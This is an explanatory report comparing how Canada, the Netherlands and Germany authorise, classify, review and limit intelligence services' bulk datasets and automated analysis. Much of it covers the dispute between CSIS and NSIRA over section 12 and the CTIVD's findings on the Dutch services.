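# Oversight of bulk datasets and automated analysis by intelligence services in Canada, the Netherlands and Germany

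## Bulk datasets, automated analysis and the bodies that oversee them

A bulk dataset is a large collection of personal data, mostly about people who are not and never will be of interest to the intelligence service that holds it. Staff search these datasets with software, and some services also run software over live communications to pick out the few they want. The people affected rarely learn of this and so cannot challenge it. Instead, the law requires courts, commissioners and review committees to check these practices on their behalf.

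The Canadian and Dutch rules deal mainly with datasets that a service wants to keep and use, while the German rules developed around the tapping of cables. The services are the Canadian Security Intelligence Service (CSIS), the Dutch general and military services (AIVD and MIVD), and Germany's foreign and domestic services (BND and BfV).

### What counts as a bulk dataset

Under the Dutch definition, a bulk dataset is a large collection that contains personal data and in which most of the data concern people or organisations that a service is not investigating and will not investigate. A list of phone masts can therefore fall outside the definition, however long it is. In the *Toezichtrapport over verwerking van bulkdatasets door de AIVD en MIVD* (2026) by CTIVD, the committee that examines whether the two Dutch services act lawfully, "large" means that staff could not workably go through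 the data item by item. Some of the files have millions of rows.

The clearest examples of bulk datasets are registers. The Dutch services use the national vehicle register, the trade register and a telecoms provider's list of subscribers. They also hold airline passenger data, which carriers are legally required to give to the Dutch border police. Other examples are leaked databases, which hackers have stolen from a company or institution and someone offers for sale. CTIVD's *Jaarverslag 2024* (2025) describes "virtual agents", who work for the services online and have acquired bulk datasets on internet marketplaces.

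These files differ considerably in what they reveal. The Evaluatiecommissie Wiv 2017, an independent committee that assessed the Dutch intelligence act of 2017, distinguished register data from behaviour data in its *Evaluatie 2020 Wet op de inlichtingen- en veiligheidsdiensten 2017*. Register data, such as a date of birth, postcode or passport number, record who or what somebody is. Behaviour data record what somebody does, such as taking a flight or phoning a particular person at a particular hour. The committee admitted that some data fit neither description, but the distinction explains why a phone directory and a month of phone records call for different safeguards even when they list the same people.

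According to the National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA), which reviews CSIS's activities after the fact, Canadian law defines a dataset as any collection of information that exists as an electronic record and has a common subject matter. Special rules, known as the dataset regime, apply when a dataset contains personal information that does not "directly and immediately" relate to a threat to Canada's security. The Canadian test therefore depends on the information's link to a threat, while the Dutch test depends on the dataset's size and on who makes up the majority of it. Services and overseers disagree about borderline cases under both tests.

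Germany's 2021 law on the BND has no comparable category for stored data. According to *Caught in the Act* (Vieth-Ditlmann and Wetzling, 2021), the law's detailed rules cover the content of communications that the BND collects in bulk, while data it buys commercially or gathers from open sources falls under other, often looser provisions. The Dutch and German services could therefore face quite different controls on the same leaked database.

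### Why services want the data

One of the clearest successes on the public record concerns Dutch people who had travelled to Syria. The AIVD and MIVD used a bulk dataset that included location metadata, which shows where devices have been, to see that some of the travellers were in an area that Islamic State then held. This was important in establishing that they had joined the group, and the services told the Evaluatiecommissie Wiv 2017 that they could not have made the link without the dataset. They sent official reports on several of these people to the Dutch immigration service.

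Other cases in the same evaluation involve investigating past events, which depends on records kept from the time. After air attacks in Syria in 2017, very probably with the nerve agent sarin, the Dutch services used a bulk dataset to work out who had been on and around the Shayrat air base while the attacks were being prepared and carried out. That analysis was decisive in naming five key figures in the Syrian chemical weapons programme.

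The Dutch interior and defence ministers give more everyday reasons for using bulk datasets in *Brief van de ministers van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties en van Defensie* (2026), their reply to the CTIVD's review. When a name comes up in connection with Russian espionage or sabotage, or with a terrorist group, the services first check it against several datasets. The result may link the person to the group or clear them. The ministers argue that this spares people more intrusive measures, because the services can then tap phones less often and more precisely. They also say that analysts look for patterns in North Sea shipping that might reveal what foreign vessels are doing near vital infrastructure.

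The evaluation committee used the telephone book of a foreign city to explain why services don't keep only the entries that matter. Nobody can say in advance which numbers an investigation will need, so it would make no sense to keep only the surnames from A to H. This is a good argument for keeping a whole directory, but it is weaker for behaviour data, where keeping everything is much worse for the people in the file.

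The evaluation's evidence that the services need bulk datasets comes from selected successes. The services wrote up most of the cases, and the committee chose from those that were not secret. The CTIVD, which has seen the classified files, also concluded that bulk datasets are of great importance to the services' work, based partly on its own case study and partly on the reasons the services gave when asking ministers for permission. But it also told the services to get better at tracing which datasets contribute to which intelligence reports. Until they can, the case for needing the data rests more on convincing examples than on any measure of how often a given dataset helps.

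### Queries, streams and patterns

Software does several quite different jobs with these data, and they intrude on people in different ways.

In a query, an analyst already knows what to look for, such as the name of a phone number's subscriber or where a certain person was on a certain day. The CTIVD considers that this keeps the intrusion to a minimum, since the search is specific and nobody examines the rest of the dataset. People who do not come up in the search are affected only in that the service holds their data. The effect on a person who does come up depends largely on the dataset, since a subscriber list gives a name, while location data may show a week of that person's movements.

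Filtering a stream means sorting communications as they pass. The BND can compel telecoms companies to give it access to fibre-optic cable traffic, much of which is foreign traffic crossing Germany. Thorsten Wetzling of the Berlin think tank interface says that by 2020 the BND was collecting 1.2 trillion internet transactions a day at a single exchange in Frankfurt. The BND searches this traffic using selectors, which are search terms such as phone numbers and email addresses. Filters are meant to remove legally protected communications before a person reads them. The system has to process everybody's traffic, including that of people who match no selector. If the selectors are well chosen and the filters work, the intrusion affects many such people but reveals little about each of them.

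In a 2018 judgment on British interception, which the Evaluatiecommissie Wiv 2017 quotes, the European Court of Human Rights thought it wrong to assume that bulk interception always intrudes more on an individual than a targeted tap. It reasoned that a targeted tap is more likely to end with someone examining a large volume of that one person's communications. This seems right where a service uses selectors, but it is less reassuring once the service begins to analyse the whole body of data.

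In pattern analysis, the analyst does not start with a name. The MIVD used bulk datasets in Afghanistan to find networks that made and distributed roadside bombs, to learn how they worked and who gave the orders, and to identify who was training others. Some of the targets were unknown when the work began. Analysts can use airline passenger data to look up the past flights of a man whom a tip describes as a jihadist, or to search the whole file for travel that points to a threat nobody had noticed. The second use processes every passenger's record and can cast suspicion on someone whom no human had any reason to look at. A bad pattern can therefore bring an innocent stranger into an investigation, which is a different harm from the wrong fact that a bad query returns about a person already in question.

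Metadata are often enough for automated analysis. In 2021, the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights treated metadata as no less worthy of protection than content. Yet Vieth-Ditlmann and Wetzling found that Germany's 2021 law exempted foreign metadata from most of its restrictions.

The legal terms differ from country to country. Canadian law distinguishes a query, which is a specific search about a person or entity, from exploitation, which is a computational analysis that yields intelligence "that would not otherwise be apparent". The Dutch term, automated data analysis, is broader and covers comparing datasets, searching them by profile and looking for patterns. Neither country's definition depends on whether the software uses artificial intelligence. However, the CTIVD warns that AI can make bulk datasets more useful and their use more intrusive.

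### The path of the data

A dataset passes through a series of stages, and each gives an overseer something different to check.

The Dutch services may acquire a dataset from an informant, another government body or a foreign service, buy one, or obtain one through what Dutch law calls special powers, such as hacking and running agents. The BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service, may compel companies in Germany to cooperate, secretly break into the systems of providers abroad, or send its search terms to a foreign service and receive the matches.

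The service then classifies the dataset to decide which rules apply. In Canada, CSIS staff designated by the minister must determine within a fixed period whether a new dataset was publicly available, mostly concerns Canadians or people in Canada, or mostly concerns foreigners abroad. In the Netherlands, the service decides whether the file is a bulk dataset and, if so, proposes a standard, restricted or strictly restricted access regime. If staff fail to recognise a bulk dataset, none of the later safeguards for bulk datasets will apply to it.

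The next step is authorisation, which involves someone outside the team that wants the data. In the Netherlands, a minister must set the rules for access before the services may use the dataset in their work. In Canada, CSIS needs approval from the minister and then from a judge for a dataset about Canadians.

Filtering removes data the service is not allowed to hold. In Canada, stored datasets are filtered before authorisation. For example, staff must delete material under solicitor-client privilege from a Canadian dataset during the sorting period. Filtering a cable stream is continuous because new traffic keeps arriving. Analysts run queries and look for patterns only after filtering.

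Access rules determine who can see the data and the results. In a 2018 review of datasets from the internet, the CTIVD described a system with an outer and an inner store. Search results stayed in the outer store until staff had permission to move them to the inner one, where many operational employees could consult them. How well such rules work depends on logging, the automatic record of who consulted what and when. The last stage is deletion, which requires the service to know where all the copies are.

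### Who approves, who reviews and who can look inside

Some oversight bodies review a service's plans before it acts. In Canada, the Intelligence Commissioner must approve certain ministerial authorisations before they take effect, and the Federal Court decides on datasets about Canadians. The Dutch TIB reviews whether permission to use many of the special powers is lawful. In Germany, a court-like part of the Independent Control Council examines orders for strategic surveillance (the collection of whole communication streams by search term), and an administrative part checks what happens later. A separate German panel, the G10 Commission, rules on interception involving communications within Germany or between Germany and other countries. The federal data protection commissioner (BfDI) inspects how the German services handle personal data.

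| Service | Who approves beforehand | Who reviews afterwards | Whose decisions bind | Who can enter the systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS | The minister or a designate, then the Intelligence Commissioner (foreign datasets); the minister, then the Federal Court (Canadian datasets); nobody outside CSIS (publicly available datasets) | NSIRA | Intelligence Commissioner and Federal Court; NSIRA only recommends | NSIRA |
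| AIVD and MIVD | The minister, who sets the access regime; for many special powers, also the TIB | CTIVD | TIB; CTIVD on complaints and on longer use of datasets obtained by special powers, otherwise it mostly recommends | CTIVD |
| BND | Independent Control Council's court-like part (strategic surveillance); G10 Commission (communications with a German end) | Independent Control Council's administrative part; BfDI | The Council's court-like part; G10 Commission | Independent Control Council; BfDI |
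| BfV | G10 Commission (interception) | BfDI | G10 Commission | BfDI |

The German rows show the position in December 2026, before a reform that gives oversight of the services to the Independent Control Council (Hausding, 2026, *Bundestag reformiert das Nachrichtendienstrecht*). DW expected the reform to start in early 2027.

Binding powers matter because ministers can reject an oversight body's recommendations. In 2020 the CTIVD recommended that the Dutch services destroy certain bulk datasets because they had assessed the data's relevance unlawfully. The ministers declined and issued a temporary regulation on bulk data instead. Since July 2024 the CTIVD has been able to issue a binding ruling when a minister extends the use of a dataset that the services obtained by special powers. The minister can appeal to the Council of State, the country's highest administrative court.

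NSIRA still has no such power. However, if it believes that CSIS has queried or exploited a dataset unlawfully, it may report this to the director of CSIS. The director must pass the report to the Federal Court, which can issue an order. In Germany, Vieth-Ditlmann and Wetzling wanted the oversight body to be able to forbid collection and order the destruction of data. They also wanted it to approve the analysis of bulk data in advance, because the 2021 law required independent approval for collecting data but not for analysing it.

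## Deciding which data falls under the bulk rules

The safeguards for bulk data apply only to files that someone has identified as bulk data, and in both Canada and the Netherlands the service's own staff make that decision. If a Dutch team treats a leaked customer file as ordinary investigative material, no minister sets an access regime for it and the CTIVD is not told about it. If CSIS decides that its ordinary investigative powers cover a list, it can keep the list without approval from the Intelligence Commissioner or the Federal Court. An overseer can still discover the mistake later, but may have to search the service's systems for a file that nobody registered.

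In Canada, the argument is about which of two legal routes applies to a file, one of which does not require CSIS to get outside approval. The Dutch services have less to gain from misclassifying a file, but their staff sometimes find the definition hard to apply.

### How Canada came to have dataset rules

Section 12 of the CSIS Act gives CSIS its basic power to investigate threats to Canada's security. It allows CSIS to collect information only as far as "strictly necessary". Before 2019, CSIS also relied on section 12 for bulk data.

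In 2015 the Security Intelligence Review Committee, NSIRA's predecessor, reviewed how CSIS acquired bulk data. According to NSIRA, the committee found no evidence that CSIS had systematically assessed whether its bulk data met the "strictly necessary" test. CSIS also lacked the processes and legal guidance the committee expected, and its practice differed from that of close allies.

The Federal Court then ruled on retention in a 2016 judgment known as the "Associated Data" decision. CSIS had kept information that was not directly related to a threat, and that it could not tie to the target of a warrant, for longer than its warrants allowed. The Court found this unlawful because section 12 did not permit it. According to Global News' *Canadian spy agency's big data program is breaking the law* (2024), the practice had lasted almost a decade, and CSIS had used the data to draw intimate insights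 into the lives of people who posed no threat.

The judgment created a difficulty for CSIS, since information about harmless people can help to identify dangerous ones. Parliament responded with the dataset regime, which took effect in July 2019. CSIS had argued for the regime and had worked with the Department of Justice on how to comply with it. The regime let CSIS keep data that was not "strictly necessary", but in return required independent approval for the more sensitive kinds.

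### Three thresholds

Section 12 sets the strictest test. CSIS needs reasonable grounds to suspect that an activity threatens Canada's security, and it may collect and keep only what is strictly necessary. The Supreme Court has described reasonable suspicion as more than mere suspicion but less than a belief based on reasonable and probable grounds. The suspicion must rest on objective facts.

The dataset regime in section 11 is less demanding. To collect a dataset, CSIS only has to consider it "relevant" to its duties. A foreign phone directory would probably qualify, because investigators often need to know who uses a number. To keep a Canadian or foreign dataset, CSIS must also show that it is "likely to assist", so it would have to explain why the directory would probably help.

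That second test places some constraint on CSIS. The *2025 Annual Report of the Intelligence Commissioner* (2026) describes a foreign dataset that CSIS had held for five years and wanted to keep. CSIS had rarely searched it, which undermined the claim that it was likely to assist. The commissioner approved the renewal but noted that a dataset's usefulness depends partly on whether CSIS has the people and resources to use it.

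| Route | Test for collecting | Test for keeping | Independent approval to keep it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 12 | Reasonable grounds to suspect a threat; strictly necessary | Strictly necessary | None |
| Publicly available dataset | Relevant to CSIS's duties | No higher test | None |
| Foreign dataset | Relevant to CSIS's duties | Likely to assist | Intelligence Commissioner |
| Canadian dataset | Relevant to CSIS's duties and within an approved class | Likely to assist | Federal Court |

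The section 12 route therefore has the strictest test but the least outside control. This makes sense if CSIS applies the test strictly, but otherwise the route becomes the easiest way to hold personal data about Canadians.

### How CSIS came to prefer section 12

The 2019 version of the *Canadian Security Intelligence Service Act* applied the regime to "every dataset" of personal information that had no direct and immediate link to a threat. CSIS at first read this literally and treated all such datasets as subject to the new rules. By April 2022, it saw the regime as applying only to data that it could not collect or keep under its other powers, and it believed that the Federal Court agreed.

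In June 2023 CSIS told NSIRA that it would prioritize collecting under section 12. It gave the example of a list of foreigners that might include some hostile actors, and said it could collect the whole list under section 12, search it, keep the entries related to a threat and destroy the rest.

NSIRA concluded that this approach was inconsistent with the Act. It accepted that some datasets belong under section 12, such as a list of Canadian extremist travellers, which itself concerns a threat. But it objected to using section 12 for personal information with no direct and immediate link to a threat. That risked creating a parallel route with a weakened section 12 test and without the independent approval that Parliament required under the dataset regime.

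NSIRA also worried that, under the fallback reading, CSIS staff could collect a dataset under section 12 and search it for intelligence before deciding whether to move it into the dataset regime to keep it. The Act already lets CSIS search a dataset before its approval in an emergency, with the Intelligence Commissioner's consent. NSIRA noted that this power would seem redundant if staff could search first under section 12.

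Something like this may have happened with the first Canadian dataset that CSIS took to the Federal Court. The unit that received the data from government departments treated everything it was given as section 12 information. Its staff looked up at least two of the names in CSIS's operational database while colleagues in other branches were discussing an application to the Court. CSIS initially told NSIRA that these were not queries, because staff had searched the operational database for names from the dataset and had not searched the dataset itself. The affidavit to the Court stated that nobody had searched for intelligence purposes. NSIRA heard conflicting accounts and could not establish why staff had run the searches.

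The Court found it reasonable, in the circumstances, for CSIS to have collected this dataset under section 12. But NSIRA doubted that the judge knew how confused CSIS was about what staff could do with the data in the meantime. The decision therefore only weakly supports CSIS's broader view of the law.

### The dataset on thousands of Canadians

NSIRA's main case study concerns a dataset with information about thousands of Canadians. Redactions hide the dataset's contents and the threat CSIS had in mind, but the sequence of decisions is fairly clear.

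CSIS first discussed using the dataset regime. A brief to other government bodies said CSIS could take the data in and use the evaluation period to determine whether it was publicly available or Canadian. Two directors general then sent the deputy director of operations a memo asking to collect the data under section 12 instead. NSIRA could not find out what prompted the switch. The memo did not mention a belief, recorded elsewhere, that some of the information was not public and was probably stolen.

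The deputy director was "not sold on the rationale", but she accepted that the information "may indeed assist" an investigation and approved the collection. CSIS then analysed the data. Under the dataset regime, this analysis would have counted as exploitation and required the Federal Court's authorisation. CSIS later justified keeping the dataset by saying it could help to analyse trends in targeting in the future.

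NSIRA found that when CSIS collected the dataset, no objective facts connected it to a threat. It agreed that the data might be useful and might even have met the "relevant" test for collecting a dataset, but usefulness was not enough under section 12. NSIRA recommended that CSIS destroy the dataset immediately, because the period for evaluating it under the dataset rules had expired and CSIS could no longer transfer it to that regime.

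### Two readings of "strictly necessary"

NSIRA started from the dictionary definitions of "strictly" and "necessary", which together mean something like "rigidly indispensable". Global News reported that CSIS called this reading "overly narrow" and said it would unreasonably impede its work. CSIS maintained that the information in the incident NSIRA had examined was strictly necessary to keep.

CSIS's objection to the dictionary definition is reasonable, because a literal reading could rule out some ordinary investigative work. Investigators can seldom show in advance that a particular list is indispensable, and many leads come to nothing.

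However, data that fails the strict test may still be available to CSIS, because the dataset regime exists to take it in. The strict reading mostly means more time and effort for CSIS, and more dependence on outside approval. CSIS found these burdens heavy, and told its minister that the regime was "incapable of managing the volume and variety of data" it needed. NSIRA put much of the blame on CSIS for not giving the regime enough staff or suitable systems. Either way, a cumbersome approval process should be improved rather than avoided by reading "strictly necessary" loosely.

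The looser reading has a worse problem, because if "may indeed assist" is enough under section 12, the supposedly stricter test is no harder to meet than "likely to assist", and arguably easier. CSIS would then have little reason to use the dataset regime for anything that might help an investigation. This reading is also hard to reconcile with the 2016 judgment, in which the Court treated "strictly necessary" as a real limit.

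In another of NSIRA's examples, CSIS analysts running an emergency search of the Canadian dataset kept partial name matches under section 12, in some cases because a name was too common to rule out. CSIS later decided not to investigate the matches without further information, and recorded that it had kept them in case the dataset was destroyed. It is difficult to see how keeping them was strictly necessary on any ordinary reading of the term.

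NSIRA's finding about the thousands of Canadians doesn't depend entirely on the meaning of "strictly necessary" either. Section 12 also requires reasonable grounds to suspect a threat, and NSIRA found none. If it was right about that, a looser reading of "strictly necessary" would not have made the collection lawful. NSIRA's argument seems stronger in both cases, even if its dictionary formula is too strict to serve as a general rule.

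Parliament has settled part of the dispute in CSIS's favour. The House of Commons' *Bill C-70, An Act respecting countering foreign interference* (2024) updated the dataset provisions, and the changes took effect in June 2024. Legislators knew about NSIRA's findings. During the bill's passage, one MP told CSIS that the review was "pretty scathing", according to the transcript on openparliament.ca.

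The current definition requires a dataset to be relevant to CSIS's duties under sections 12 to 16, but covers only datasets that CSIS cannot collect or keep under those sections (Government of Canada, 2024). It replaces the earlier test of a direct and immediate link to a threat. The change appears to make the regime the fallback that CSIS had said it was, so staff now have to consider section 12 first.

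The new definition leaves "strictly necessary" undefined and makes its meaning more important. The more data CSIS can fit under section 12, the less falls within the dataset regime and reaches an independent decision-maker. While the bill was before Parliament, the Intelligence Commissioner told MPs, in testimony on openparliament.ca, that section 12 datasets were outside his jurisdiction. He had seen some recent CSIS policies that appeared serious and was looking forward to a new NSIRA report on how the system would work.

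The Federal Court's decision on the first Canadian dataset did not resolve the question because CSIS had not told the judge its full position. NSIRA recommended that CSIS do so in its next application. CSIS also agreed to give the Court an uncensored copy of the review.

### Four doubts about the Dutch definition

The Dutch services have to decide whether a file meets the definition of a bulk dataset. They have no comparable choice between a route with bulk safeguards and one without. The CTIVD found in June 2026 that it is usually fairly easy to tell whether a file is a bulk dataset, but it identified four points on which the services, and sometimes the CTIVD itself, could be unsure.

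One question is what counts as personal data. A phone number may belong to one person, but it may also be out of use, shared by several people or attached to a device. An IP address, which identifies a connection on a network, may belong to an internal router. A list of either can therefore be personal data in one context and purely technical data in another.

It can also be hard to establish what makes up the majority of a dataset. Some files combine many kinds of technical data with some personal details. Staff then have to judge whether a file contains enough clearly personal data to be a bulk dataset, and the definition includes no method of counting.

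The third doubt concerns files about an organisation that is itself under investigation, such as the membership list of an extremist group. The list could count as targeted data because the group is a target, or as bulk data because the services may not intend to investigate most of its members. The definition refers to "persons and/or organisations" that are not under investigation, which leaves it unclear whether to apply it to the group or to the people on the list.

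The definition gives no rule for where one dataset ends and another begins. Staff may have to decide whether to merge several small files or split a large one. That decision affects which access regime applies and when the services have to stop using the data. Splitting a file could also make each part look less revealing than the whole.

The first three doubts are more serious because a wrong answer can exclude a file from the bulk rules. The people in it then suffer the same intrusion without the protection those rules provide. The CTIVD recommended clarifying the definition, or how staff should apply it, so that the rules cover every collection that is as intrusive as a bulk dataset. Staff would then focus on what the data reveals about people, which seems a better guide than the proportion of technical rows in a file.

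### Relying on staff to notice

Under the Dutch services' joint policy, members of an intelligence team can report a new dataset to a specialist team, which decides whether it is a bulk dataset. The specialists see only the datasets their colleagues report. The CTIVD considered this process strongly dependent on individual judgement.

Some datasets never went through the procedure. The MIVD in particular handled a number of older sets in other ways, partly because it keeps certain work in separate compartments. Compartments protect secrets but also make it harder to keep a complete list of what the service holds. The CTIVD found that files had sometimes wrongly not been recognised as bulk datasets, but it gave no figure.

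In the cases the CTIVD examined, staff had removed unnecessary data before making the rest available to investigators, even where they had not followed the reporting procedure. The CTIVD also found no prohibited categories of data, such as medical information, in its sample. But the sample consisted of known bulk datasets, so it is weak evidence about files that staff failed to recognise as bulk datasets. Some departments had exempted bulk datasets that they used for supporting work, which the CTIVD found unlawful.

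CSIS similarly relies on its collectors. Its policy had "employees who collect the dataset" determine which legal power applied. NSIRA found that operational staff, including people who mainly dealt with bulk information, had not had enough training to recognise a dataset. Their only mandatory training, in 2019, was based on an interpretation that CSIS later abandoned. The course for intelligence officers originally included workshops where they practised telling section 11 datasets from section 12 information, but CSIS dropped these after March 2020.

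An interim direction from 2021 made the boundary even less clear. It allowed staff to hold threat-related and other information temporarily when the two were "inextricably co-mingled", but did not define the phrase. The permitted period was much longer than the 90 days that the dataset regime allows for evaluation. In practice, units kept this material on their own shared drives, with no central monitoring or access controls. Staff could therefore hold material that was effectively a dataset without ever classifying it as one.

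### Public, purchased and leaked data

Whether a dataset is "publicly available" matters much more legally in Canada than in the Netherlands. The Government of Canada's *Canadian Security Intelligence Service Act* (2024) lets CSIS collect a dataset it reasonably believes is publicly available, then keep, search and analyse it without outside approval. CSIS may also disclose it.

*Squaring the Constitutional Circle with CSIS Datasets* (Forcese and West, 2019) singles out this category as a point of dispute in the original bill. One proposal would have excluded any dataset in which people had a reasonable expectation of privacy. A witness explaining the bill objected that such an expectation depends on context and might differ according to who was using the data (testimony on openparliament.ca).

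The witness was right that context matters, but that is also the strongest reason for checking. A person may accept that strangers can look up a detail online and still object to an intelligence service combining it with thousands of others. NSIRA found that CSIS's policies did not require staff to consider reasonable expectations of privacy when they evaluated public datasets. Data that anyone can buy can include details that the people it describes never made public. NSIRA was especially concerned about data brokers, companies that trade in personal information and may have gathered it unlawfully.

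Craig Forcese told MPs, according to openparliament.ca, that the loose definition of "dataset" was tolerable because independent people would authorise collection in advance. No independent person authorises CSIS's collection of publicly available datasets, so for those the definition has to provide most of the protection.

In the Netherlands, a public dataset can still be a bulk dataset. Its availability is one of the factors the services weigh when they propose an access regime, so wrongly classing data as public usually leads to looser access rather than removing the bulk safeguards. The CTIVD still found the services' approach questionable. They sometimes classed data from a foreign partner as publicly accessible because it had probably come from a public source, without being able to confirm this. They could also treat data as public, regardless of price, when somebody had briefly offered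 it for sale online or when they had bought it from a company.

None of this was unlawful, but the CTIVD doubted that it revealed much about the intrusion. It recommended treating data as non-public whenever the services cannot establish that it was public. It also wanted the rules to account for leaked data, which may be accessible to everyone even though the people concerned did not publish it.

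Leaked data is a substantial part of what the Dutch services collect online. The CTIVD's *Toezichtrapport over de inzet van virtuele agenten* (2024) examined the work of five virtual agents between January 2020 and June 2023. In that period virtual agents acquired dozens of bulk datasets, some with tens of millions of records, mostly about people in countries that the services were investigating. Much of the data came from the internal systems of companies and institutions. In a few cases the services had given too little weight to the intrusion, and the CTIVD stressed that the intrusion was not minor just because the data had briefly been public.

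Dutch law allows virtual agents to commit certain offences, which can include handling stolen data, when they have explicit instructions. CSIS, by contrast, promised during the passage of the 2019 reform not to collect hacked or stolen datasets, and later wrote this into policy. It reasoned that people have a much higher expectation of privacy in such data, even if hostile states already have it. But the promise may offer less protection than it appears to, because the data in CSIS's case study was probably stolen, and CSIS collected it under section 12.

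The Dutch services must also classify how they obtained a dataset, because they face stricter limits on keeping data from special powers, such as running agents, than data they bought or received from an informant. Under the CTIVD's approach, registering on a website and paying does not count as interacting with a seller, but discussing a particular method of payment does. In a few cases, the MIVD wrongly filed datasets from virtual agents under the power to use informants, which would have allowed it to keep them longer. After the CTIVD wrote to the director and the minister in November 2023, the MIVD changed its policy and destroyed the datasets.

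### One file under both laws

An invented example shows how much can depend on the first decision. Suppose a freight company in a foreign port ships parts for a missile programme. Hackers steal its customer file and post it on an open forum for two days, then a seller offers it for a few hundred dollars. The file contains the names, phone numbers and addresses of 200,000 customers, 8,000 of them Canadian, and 5 million login records with IP addresses but no names. Investigators already suspect 60 of the customers.

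CSIS would begin with section 12. It has reasonable grounds to suspect the company and the 60 customers, so it could probably keep their records and whatever shows how the shipments worked. On NSIRA's reading, it could not keep everyone else's details just in case they proved useful. On CSIS's reading, staff could search the whole file and keep the matches. They might also argue that they needed the rest to understand the network, and nobody independent would have to approve that argument.

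If CSIS concluded that section 12 did not cover the remaining customers, it would turn to the dataset regime. The file is 96% foreign, so CSIS would have to remove the Canadians' records and get the Intelligence Commissioner's approval to keep the rest. But an employee who downloaded the file during the two days it was on the forum might call it publicly available, which would require no outside approval. CSIS's policy against hacked data should prevent both outcomes if the employee knew or admitted where the file had come from.

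For the Dutch services, the names and phone numbers are clearly personal data. It is less obvious what the majority of the file is, because the answer depends on whether one counts rows or people. Nearly all the rows are technical records, but 199,940 of the 200,000 customers are of no known interest. An employee might also regard the whole file as targeted data, because the company is under investigation. The definition's purpose favours treating the file as a bulk dataset, and a specialist team would probably agree.

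The minister would then have to set an access regime, although the two days on the forum might count in favour of a lighter one. If a virtual agent had bargained with the seller, the stricter limits for special powers would also apply. These safeguards depend on the team that obtained the file reporting it. Otherwise, the services could hold the details of nearly 200,000 uninvolved people as ordinary investigative data.

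## Authorising a bulk dataset and limiting how long it is kept

In Canada, most of the independent scrutiny of a bulk dataset comes before CSIS uses it. Except in an emergency, CSIS needs approval to use a foreign or Canadian dataset, and can then keep the data for years. The Dutch services can start using a bulk dataset once a minister has decided who may see it. Independent control over retention comes later, when they want to keep certain datasets for more than 18 months.

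CSIS needs no outside approval to keep publicly available datasets, and the Dutch services need none to keep data that they bought or received from a foreign partner.

### How CSIS gets permission

Before CSIS collects data about Canadians, the minister defines the classes of Canadian datasets it may collect, and the Intelligence Commissioner must approve each class. Foreign and publicly available datasets don't need to belong to an approved class.

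After collection, designated employees have a fixed period to classify the dataset. They can decrypt, translate and organise the data, but nobody may query or exploit it. They must delete personal information that is irrelevant to CSIS's work if this leaves the dataset intact. They must also delete private health information from Canadian and foreign datasets and remove records about Canadians from foreign ones. If a Canadian dataset falls outside every approved class, CSIS must destroy it or ask the minister for a new class. That request pauses the classification period until the commissioner approves the class.

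A publicly available dataset requires no further steps. The Act does not limit how long CSIS may keep it, so the only limit is CSIS's internal policy.

The minister or a designate must authorise the retention of a foreign dataset, and the commissioner must approve the authorisation. The minister designated the director of CSIS in September 2019 and confirmed the designation in July 2025. In practice, CSIS asks its own director for authorisation, and the commissioner is the only person outside the service whose approval it needs.

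For a Canadian dataset, CSIS needs the minister's approval and then the Federal Court's, which can come with conditions.

Authorisations for foreign and Canadian datasets expire, but CSIS can apply again. If it does not, it must destroy the dataset within 30 days of the expiry date. If it applies in time, it can keep the dataset while it waits for a decision, but it may not query or exploit it after the old authorisation expires.

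### What changed in 2024

The Government of Canada's *Countering Foreign Interference Act* (2024), which began as Bill C-70, kept these steps but lengthened most of the periods. The changes took effect on 20 June 2024, and the Intelligence Commissioner (2024) applied them to a foreign dataset seven weeks later.

| | July 2019 to June 2024 | Since June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation period | 90 days | 180 days |
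| Life of an approved class | One year | Up to two years |
| Retention of a foreign dataset | Up to five years, renewable | Up to ten years, renewable |
| Retention of a Canadian dataset | Up to two years, renewable | Up to five years, renewable |
| Retention of a publicly available dataset | No limit in the Act | No limit in the Act |
| Emergency use before approval | Queries | Queries and exploitation |
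| Deadline for the minister or director to decide on a foreign dataset | None | None |

CSIS had complained to NSIRA in November 2022 that 90 days was too short and had often caused it to miss opportunities to collect data. The Government of Canada's *Parliamentary Committee Notes* (2024) explain that staff may have to decrypt and translate a file, remove protected information and prepare the application within that period. The extension seems reasonable, since nobody may search the data for intelligence during the evaluation.

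The rules on when the period starts are more open to abuse. If CSIS collects information under its ordinary investigative powers and later concludes that it is a dataset, the 180 days start on the day it reaches that conclusion. The provision sets no deadline for doing so, so CSIS could already have held the information for a long time. The period for data collected abroad starts when a designated employee receives it. CSIS must hand over or destroy such data "as soon as feasible", again with no fixed deadline.

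The government justified the longer retention periods by arguing that the information stays useful for more than two or five years. This is probably true of much of it. The commissioner's workload is also growing, with 14 decisions in 2025, the most in a single year according to the Office of the Intelligence Commissioner's *2025 Annual Report*. But an expiry date also forces CSIS to explain what it has done with the data. The Government of Canada's *Amendments to the CSIS Act* states that "all of the safeguards remain", and the same people do still decide, but less often. Keeping a Canadian dataset for ten years now takes two court authorisations instead of at least five, and keeping a foreign dataset that long takes one approval instead of two.

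Approved classes also come up for review less often. In May 2025 the Intelligence Commissioner (2025) considered the second renewal of a class dating from 2023. The minister had updated the supporting documents to address remarks the commissioner had made a year earlier. When classes last two years, such a correction can take twice as long.

The amendments also loosened the test for a class of datasets. The old wording could mean that every possible dataset in a class had to be capable of producing relevant results, which the government considered impossible to establish in advance. The minister now only has to conclude that datasets in the class could produce such results. The government pointed out that the Federal Court still examines each Canadian dataset before CSIS can keep it.

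CSIS may now use Canadian datasets for security screening, for example of immigration applicants, and may share foreign and Canadian datasets on terms set in the authorisation. It previously had to remove health records, privileged material and Canadians' records from datasets, but now has to take only "reasonable measures" to do so. This standard is realistic for a file with millions of entries, but it makes a missed record harder to treat as a breach. CSIS can choose to treat a foreign dataset that includes Canadians as a Canadian dataset. It then needs only one authorisation for the whole file, but that authorisation must come from the Federal Court and lasts at most five years.

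### Ten applications and no deadline

When the regime began, CSIS already held bulk data that it needed approval to keep under the new rules. The law treated this data as if CSIS had collected it on 13 July 2019. On 11 October, the last day of the evaluation period, CSIS sent its director ten applications for foreign datasets.

The commissioner approved the first of them fourteen months later, on 16 December 2020. By December 2022, NSIRA had counted only three approvals in three years.

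This was possible because the Act sets a deadline for CSIS to bring a foreign dataset to the director's attention but none for the director to decide. In his first decision, the commissioner had asked for a better explanation of why such old data was still likely to assist CSIS. CSIS added the explanation to the remaining applications as an appendix and did not treat them as new submissions. It told NSIRA that the edits took time because it was short of resources, and that no statutory deadline applied.

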